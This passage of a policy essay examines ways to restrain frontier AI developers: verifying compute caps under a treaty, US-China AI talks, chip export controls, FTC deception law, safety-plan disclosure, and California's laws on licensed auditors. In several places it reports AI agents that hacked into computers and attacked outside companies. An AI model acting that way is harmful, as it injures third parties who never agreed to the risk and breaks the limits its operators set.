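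As algorithms improve, a treaty needs a lower cap on computing. If the computing required for a dangerous capability fell by two-thirds each year, a developer that needed 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years. Better algorithms are hard to monitor because outsiders cannot photograph them and researchers can develop them with relatively few chips. A treaty can also forbid new releases of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but users can adapt the copies already in circulation with far less computing than the original training needed.

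Even when inspectors know about a data centre, they can't tell from outside whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. They need trustworthy records of what the chips have been doing.

Inspectors would also need to visit many data centres. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2023 estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. With 3,000 visits a year, inspectors could see each of the larger data centres at least twice a year, but they would need three to ten years to see all the others once.

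The American National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons that states can count and cap, and that countries are really competing over computing, factories and talent. This is a strong objection to a treaty on AI as a whole, but a weaker one to a cap on the largest training runs, where states can count the chips. But governments want those chips for economic growth, so they would lose more by accepting a cap than by giving up sarin.

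### How long the missing tools might take

The most thorough assessment, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), concludes that states could not verify compliance today with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion already assumes that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can spread training across many sites. The researchers are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, which armies will not want foreigners to examine.

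*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence that could be checked against one another. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. States could start using these human sources fairly soon, but the results would depend on how many staff knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

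Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that inspectors' physical access could often replace the missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates site inspections as usable now, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. States could therefore have a treaty sooner if they accepted more intrusive inspections than if they waited for less intrusive methods.

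New tools are meant to reduce that intrusion. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. The participants inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data, so each learned the result without seeing the other's secrets. Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models but would not trust it against a determined effort by the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee, and he expects a robust system to take a few years.

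Engineers have begun building parts of a verification system. Amodo, a hardware company that stands to gain from demand for verification, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is piloting equipment that checks a data centre's declared work by running it again. The start-up Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its test system and publish the results, including any failures. Those results should be better evidence than a company's own account.

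Even if the serious effort had begun at the time of the Oxford assessment, five years would run to the middle of 2030. Frontier developers will probably have trained many generations of models by then.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would have to lead any such agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that they form a coalition to cap the size of training runs and verify the cap by tracking chips, but the two countries' talks have been much more modest.

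In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September, they added a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, noted that the White House gave no start date and that the two governments had not specified which incidents would count or what information they would share.

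The channel might be used for attacks like those AI agents carried out this summer. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggested that it could be used when an agent breaks into computers in either country. He added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents. The channel therefore depends on domestic rules, and the US federal government has so far preferred voluntary ones.

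In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

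A warning channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country may build, let anyone inspect a data centre or penalise anyone. At a panel discussion reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so each side has reason to fear that a pause would help the other. IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures now, which would not commit either government to a limit.

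### What chip controls have achieved

Washington did not need China's consent to restrict chip exports, because American companies design most of the best chips. Owners in China hold only about 1.1 million of the chips that Epoch counted, or less than 6 per cent of the world total. The export controls are probably one reason the share is so low. However, some of the chips with no known owner may also be in China, and the count doesn't include computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

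On 16 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to restrict that renting. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre in any country if it gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing. The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre has already installed. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the smallest amount satellites can reliably detect, and satellites can't show who is renting a chip, so officials will rely on data centres' records of their customers and those customers' owners.

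The earlier controls were weakly enforced and had legal gaps. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, Bessent said four government agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule themselves. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

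Enforcement could also harm the country that imposes it. China threatened countermeasures, and it controls much of the world's supply of several minerals that American manufacturers need. President Trump has also suggested letting Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in a few years, once newer chips have surpassed them, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported. A government's threat to withhold chips is less convincing if it may soon allow their sale for other reasons.

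The controls slow Chinese developers without requiring them to be careful. They don't slow American companies, and they may give China a reason to race harder. But they could become part of an agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could replace broad bans with narrower conditions. China would then get chips in return for accepting inspections, and could lose access to them if it cheated. China would presumably want inspections of American data centres too, and could threaten to withhold minerals if it didn't get them.

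### Do market signals travel better?

Market signals cross borders more easily than law does. The Future of Life Institute can publish a safety grade for a Chinese developer as easily as for an American one, without a treaty, and a customer in Brazil can act on it. A certificate can also be valid in many countries at once. But signals restrain only developers that need the approval of the people reading them.

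Many Chinese developers may not need foreign customers. A company that earns 20 per cent of its income abroad and the rest from domestic customers and the state would lose a fifth of its prize if every foreign customer left. In the race game with a 0.6 risk of disaster, a careless firm had to lose about 44 per cent of its prize to be deterred. A government that regards AI as a strategic priority could also make up the loss. American developers with large defence contracts may be similarly protected, since their government also wants to win.

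Open-weight models weaken the connection between customer and developer still further. A business that downloads a model may pay its developer nothing, so the developer loses little except prestige and perhaps some future sales if the business rejects it. The developer may not know who its users are, and a certificate for the original model isn't reliable evidence about an altered version. An insurer can charge the business that uses the model, but the premium affects the developer only if enough users choose a safer alternative.

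Open weights do let outsiders test a model thoroughly without asking its developer for access. Cloud companies and large businesses could use those tests to decide which models to offer, wherever the models were made. This would put some pressure on developers that want foreign users, but the pressure would apply only to the finished model.

Governments can use the law to put pressure on foreign developers by restricting what they need from abroad, chiefly chips and access to markets. They have little control over a model that people have already copied. Singh reports that Chinese developers are worried Washington might restrict or ban their open-weight models. A ban would stop most American businesses from using these models openly, but those businesses are also the users most likely to have paid attention to a bad safety grade without a ban.

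## How law can give market signals force

Governments can use the law to make market signals more reliable without deciding how companies must build their models. They can punish false safety claims, make companies publish their safety plans, or license private inspectors and give developers a reason to hire them. Compulsory insurance also combines law and markets, because the state requires the coverage and insurers set its price.

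### Punishing false promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A company doesn't have to promise that it will test its models, but if it makes that promise and breaks it, it may have deceived its customers. The state can then sanction the company. In Han and colleagues' commitment model, promises do not hold without sanctions.

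Under a policy the commission adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them or that anyone was harmed.

Suppose a developer tells businesses that it tests every model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, then releases one without testing it. The claim is specific, the developer's own records would show that it was false, and a business choosing an agent to run on its network would care whether the model had been tested. A promise to pause development if the risks became too great is much harder to enforce, because the developer decides what counts as too great and the commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

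Deception law gives little protection to people outside the transaction. Someone whose computer an AI agent attacks may never have heard of the developer's promises. The law covers harm to third parties only where customers also care about it, and reputation has the same limit.

The commission could use the ban on unfair practices against a careless developer even if the developer had promised nothing. It would have to show that a practice was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits didn't outweigh the injury. But it would then have to weigh a model's dangers against its usefulness, and would know much less about both than the developer.

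FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, as ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes, but usually not for a company's first deceptive claim. The commission normally starts with an order to stop, which often lasts 20 years. If the company violates the order, a court can impose up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate. A single violation that continued for a year could cost $19 million, and the total could be far higher if each misled customer counted separately. In 2021, the Supreme Court took away the commission's quickest way to make companies repay their customers, leaving a slower one for dishonest or fraudulent conduct.

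Facebook's case shows how the penalties can grow. In 2012, the company settled charges that it had misled users about their privacy, and paid no fine. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, over alleged violations of that settlement. A first broken promise therefore costs a company little, but a company already under an order has much more to lose. The two settlements were seven years apart, which would be a very long time in frontier AI.

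### Why promises may become vaguer

A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. For example, a precise safety promise might bring a developer business worth 4 but expose it to an expected legal cost of 3, because it might break the promise by mistake. If a vague promise would bring business worth 2 with almost no legal risk, the developer gains about 2 rather than 1 by being vague, and customers learn less. Even careful companies can respond this way, because the commission doesn't need to prove that a company intended to deceive.

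Nike went further and stopped publishing. An activist, Marc Kasky, had sued it over its statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002, the California Supreme Court ruled that the state's false advertising laws could apply to those statements. Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report, settled the case in 2003 for $1.5 million, and did not publish another until 2005. This is only one case, under state law, but it shows that the threat of a lawsuit can stop a company from publishing accurate statements as well as false ones.

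Companies can also change a promise before they break it. In 2004, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share its customers' personal data, then changed its policy and rented out data it had already collected. Those customers had given the company their data in return for the promise. Customers usually give up nothing in return for a pledge about models that a company has not yet built. In February 2026, Anthropic openly weakened its pledge to pause, so the FTC would struggle to argue that later customers had relied on the old version.

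### The 2026 inquiry

The FTC opened its inquiry into frontier developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry also covered METR, which had analysed agent incidents for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's records could help the commission check what the companies say. But companies may show evaluators less if they expect a regulator to obtain the evaluators' files.

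On 14 October, the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, it asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The marketing material matters because a deception case needs a public claim to compare with what the company did. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

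On 26 October, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November, it had taken no formal action against either company and had set no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Even without an accusation, the investigation already carries some weight. Anthropic warned investors that it could bring significant costs and force the company to change the design of its models.

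Ferguson, the commission's chair, told Reuters in September that records of the incidents showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, companies will find it harder to blame their models. Only two of the commission's five seats are filled, both by Republicans. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reports that Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in 2025, which gave the White House more control over regulators. The administration's view of the industry could therefore influence how far the inquiry goes.

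State governments can act without the commission. At least eight have sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. They claim that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT had been adequately tested for safety. The states want tougher safeguards, Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. OpenAI says ChatGPT has built-in protections for children and that it will keep improving them.

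These suits mainly concern children and other people who use the chatbot, although the states also cite agents that hacked into other companies. The suits could cost much more than any fine in the state laws on frontier AI. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' addiction to social media, after a similar campaign by states.

### Making companies publish a safety plan

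Disclosure laws can require companies to publish information that deception law would let them withhold. Laws such as California's SB 53 require a company to publish a safety framework but let it decide what the framework contains. Readers can then reward or punish the company for what it publishes. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The state doesn't have to show that a statement influenced a customer, so the ban protects outsiders better than Section 5 of the FTC Act does.

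Disclosure can affect companies even when most of the harm falls on outsiders. James Hamilton's "Pollution as News" (1995) found that companies in the American government's first public inventory of factories' toxic emissions lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of its release in 1989. In "Information as Regulation" (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut emissions more than others in their industries.

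Those losses were small for large companies, and investors may have expected clean-up costs or new laws rather than lost customers. Unlike the inventory's figures, an AI safety framework describes a company's plans in the company's own words, so a reader can't easily tell whether it is stricter than a rival's.

Legislators could ask for comparable figures, such as the number of security incidents or the hours that outside testers had with a model before its release. Companies would have fewer ways to hide a weak practice behind careful wording, though they might improve the published figures by neglecting work that the figures did not measure. Companies could also publish accurate figures and keep racing if customers and investors did not respond.

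### Licensed private regulators

In "Regulatory Markets" (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a larger role for private companies. Under their scheme, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer covered by the law has to hire one. The regulators compete to invent better and cheaper methods, and the government can revoke the licence of any that fails. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate.

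The market would supply skills that governments struggle to hire, and a private regulator could work for developers in several countries. Unlike with a voluntary certificate, developers could not opt out. But they could still choose the most lenient regulator, unless the government noticed its leniency and revoked its licence. Where accidents are rare, the accident rate would not help the government identify lenient regulators.

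Bova, Di Stefano and Han examine how to pay these regulators in "Vigilant Incentives Help Regulatory Markets Improve AI Safety" (2023). They model companies and private regulators that copy whichever strategies earn more. They warn that a bounty for each unsafe company caught may give regulators little reason to invest in better methods, because companies may adjust their behaviour to how hard their regulator looks.

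A simplified example, not from their paper, shows how this happens. A thorough inspection costs the regulator 2 and catches 80 per cent of unsafe companies, while a cursory one costs nothing and catches 10 per cent. The regulator earns a bounty of 10 for each unsafe company it catches. If companies take care only when they face a thorough regulator, that regulator catches nobody, loses 2 on each inspection and goes out of business. The cursory regulator inspects only unsafe companies and earns an average of 1 per inspection.

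Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. In the example, suppose the government pays 10 for each inspection and later finds half of the cases that regulators miss. The thorough regulator earns 8 and the cursory one earns 5.5. If the government found only a fifth of the missed cases, the cursory regulator would earn 8.2 and drive out the thorough one. The scheme works only if the government finds more than about 22 per cent of missed cases.

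A government that uses private regulators therefore still needs experts who can repeat some of the tests, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. That experiment supports the general idea of rewarding accurate inspections, but nobody has tested the full scheme with AI companies.

### A certificate in return for legal protection

Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a voluntary system in "A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence" (2025). Government-licensed private bodies would set safety standards and certify developers that met them. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, and the private body could also withdraw the protection if the developer broke the standards.

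This solves a problem with ordinary certificates, which customers may pay too little for. If a developer expects misuse claims of $200 million a year and certification costs $50 million, it gains $150 million by joining, even if no customer notices. The state creates this reward by taking away some of victims' rights to damages.

The bargain also changes the developer's reasons for taking care. Without protection, a $60 million precaution that halved those misuse claims would save it a net $40 million. With protection, it has no claims to reduce, so it takes the precaution only if the private body requires it. If that body set a weak standard, victims of misuse would be worse off, because they would have lost their right to damages in return for an inspection that did not protect them.

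### What California enacted

California's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's proposal. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, as the bill's source. In an early version, the Attorney General would have authorised private bodies to certify models. A developer with a certified model could have asked a court to presume that it had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes how legislators removed that presumption. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a later plan to write a minimum standard and a more demanding "advanced safety standard", which legislators also dropped.

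The governor signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organizations accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not payments that depend on the findings. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the organizations would still want to keep their clients.

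Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer might pay for an audit in the hope that it will help in court, but it can't predict how much weight the court will give it. Victims keep their full right to sue, which is an advantage over Ball's scheme.

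On the same day, the governor signed AB 1405, which regulates the auditors. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. They can't audit systems they helped to build, and they can't negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. They must tell the client about any gaps in the evidence or access they had. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), breaking these rules can lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General.

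Legislators weakened this bill too. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but under the final law they can start discussing a job as soon as the audit ends. The required report goes to the client, not the public. The law lets auditors charge reasonable fees, so developers will still choose and pay their own auditors.

California has in effect set rules for an auditing profession before requiring frontier developers to use it. MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards audit requirements. Setting the rules first makes some sense, because compulsory audits are of little use without competent auditors. But until legislators require audits, a careless developer can avoid the system by not asking for one.

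### Does the threat of law make companies more careful?

A law can influence companies before anyone passes it. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett studied this in "Self-Regulation and Social Welfare" (2000). In their theory, people who want less pollution have to spend time and money campaigning for a law. Companies can prevent the campaign by cutting pollution just enough that the law no longer seems worth the effort.

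For example, a law might spare the public harm worth 10, while a campaign for it would cost 4. If companies did nothing, the campaign would be worthwhile. If they voluntarily removed harm worth 6, the law would prevent only 4 more, which would just cover the cost of the campaign. The public would be as well off as if it had paid for the campaign and won, and the companies would avoid the stricter law. But if the campaign cost 9, companies would only have to remove harm worth 1 to make it not worthwhile. People who struggle to organise therefore get much less from voluntary action. The possible victims of a future AI accident are in this position because they don't yet know who they are.

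Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory by comparing toxic emissions across American states. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, since organised citizens can campaign more easily. Companies cut emissions more in states where that threat was greater. This is evidence that political pressure leads companies to take more care voluntarily, though states with many conservationists may also have had stricter officials, or customers who cared more about pollution.

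If the theory is right, voluntary AI safety work should weaken when legislation looks unlikely. The leading developers did weaken their promises to pause while the White House was trying to block state rules, but competition between them could also explain the change. They later held back models after their agents had attacked outsiders, so accidents and lawsuits may have mattered more than the prospect of a new law.

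### Do voluntary steps weaken support for law?

Voluntary action can also prevent a law even when it does too little. In "Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?" (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom might demand environmental rules. They tested how each group's support for regulation changed when companies took voluntary steps to reduce the harm they caused.

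Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter government rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. These results come from experiments, so they avoid the main problem with the study of American states, where several things differed at once. But the experiments measured what people said they wanted, and a legislature can still pass a law after some of the law's supporters lose interest.

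Whether the public loses from a voluntary programme depends on how likely a law was without it. Suppose the programme would cut a harm by 20 per cent and a law would cut it by 60 per cent. With no programme and an even chance of the law, the expected cut is 30 per cent. If the programme lowers the chance of the law to 40 per cent, the expected cut rises to 36 per cent. If it lowers the chance to 10 per cent, the expected cut falls to 24 per cent. The public is worse off with the programme if the chance drops below 25 per cent.

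The White House accord of September 2026 resembles the programmes that had the strongest effect, because most of the leading American developers joined it and its demands were modest. It could make legislators feel less need to act. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly asked for binding rules, which companies trying to head off a law would not normally do. The two companies may expect to shape those rules, or may want a law that stops their rivals from taking advantage of their caution.

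### Comparing the restraints

The table describes each restraint as it worked or as its supporters proposed it by the end of 2026.

| | Harms it reaches | Can a firm opt out? | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Mainly those customers notice | It can ignore critics | Customers, staff, reviewers | Lost business or staff |
| Certification | Those the standard covers | Yes | An assessor the firm usually hires | Loss of the certificate |
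| Insurance | Insured losses, up to a limit | Yes, unless cover is compulsory | The insurer | Higher premiums or refused claims |
| Voluntary commitments | Those the firm chooses | Yes | Mostly the firm | Mainly criticism |
| Law against false promises | Mainly those that matter to customers | Yes, by promising less | FTC and state attorneys general | At federal level, usually an order first and fines later |
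| Compulsory safety plans | Catastrophic risks, in the firm's own terms | No, but it can rewrite the plan | Attorney General and readers | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Licensed private regulators | Those the government or regulator targets | Not in Hadfield and Clark's scheme; yes in Ball's and California's | Private bodies under state oversight | The right to operate, legal protection or, in California, useful evidence in court |
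| Direct regulation | Any the law covers, including harm to outsiders | Only by avoiding the law's reach | A public regulator | In the EU, up to 3% of turnover or withdrawal of the model |
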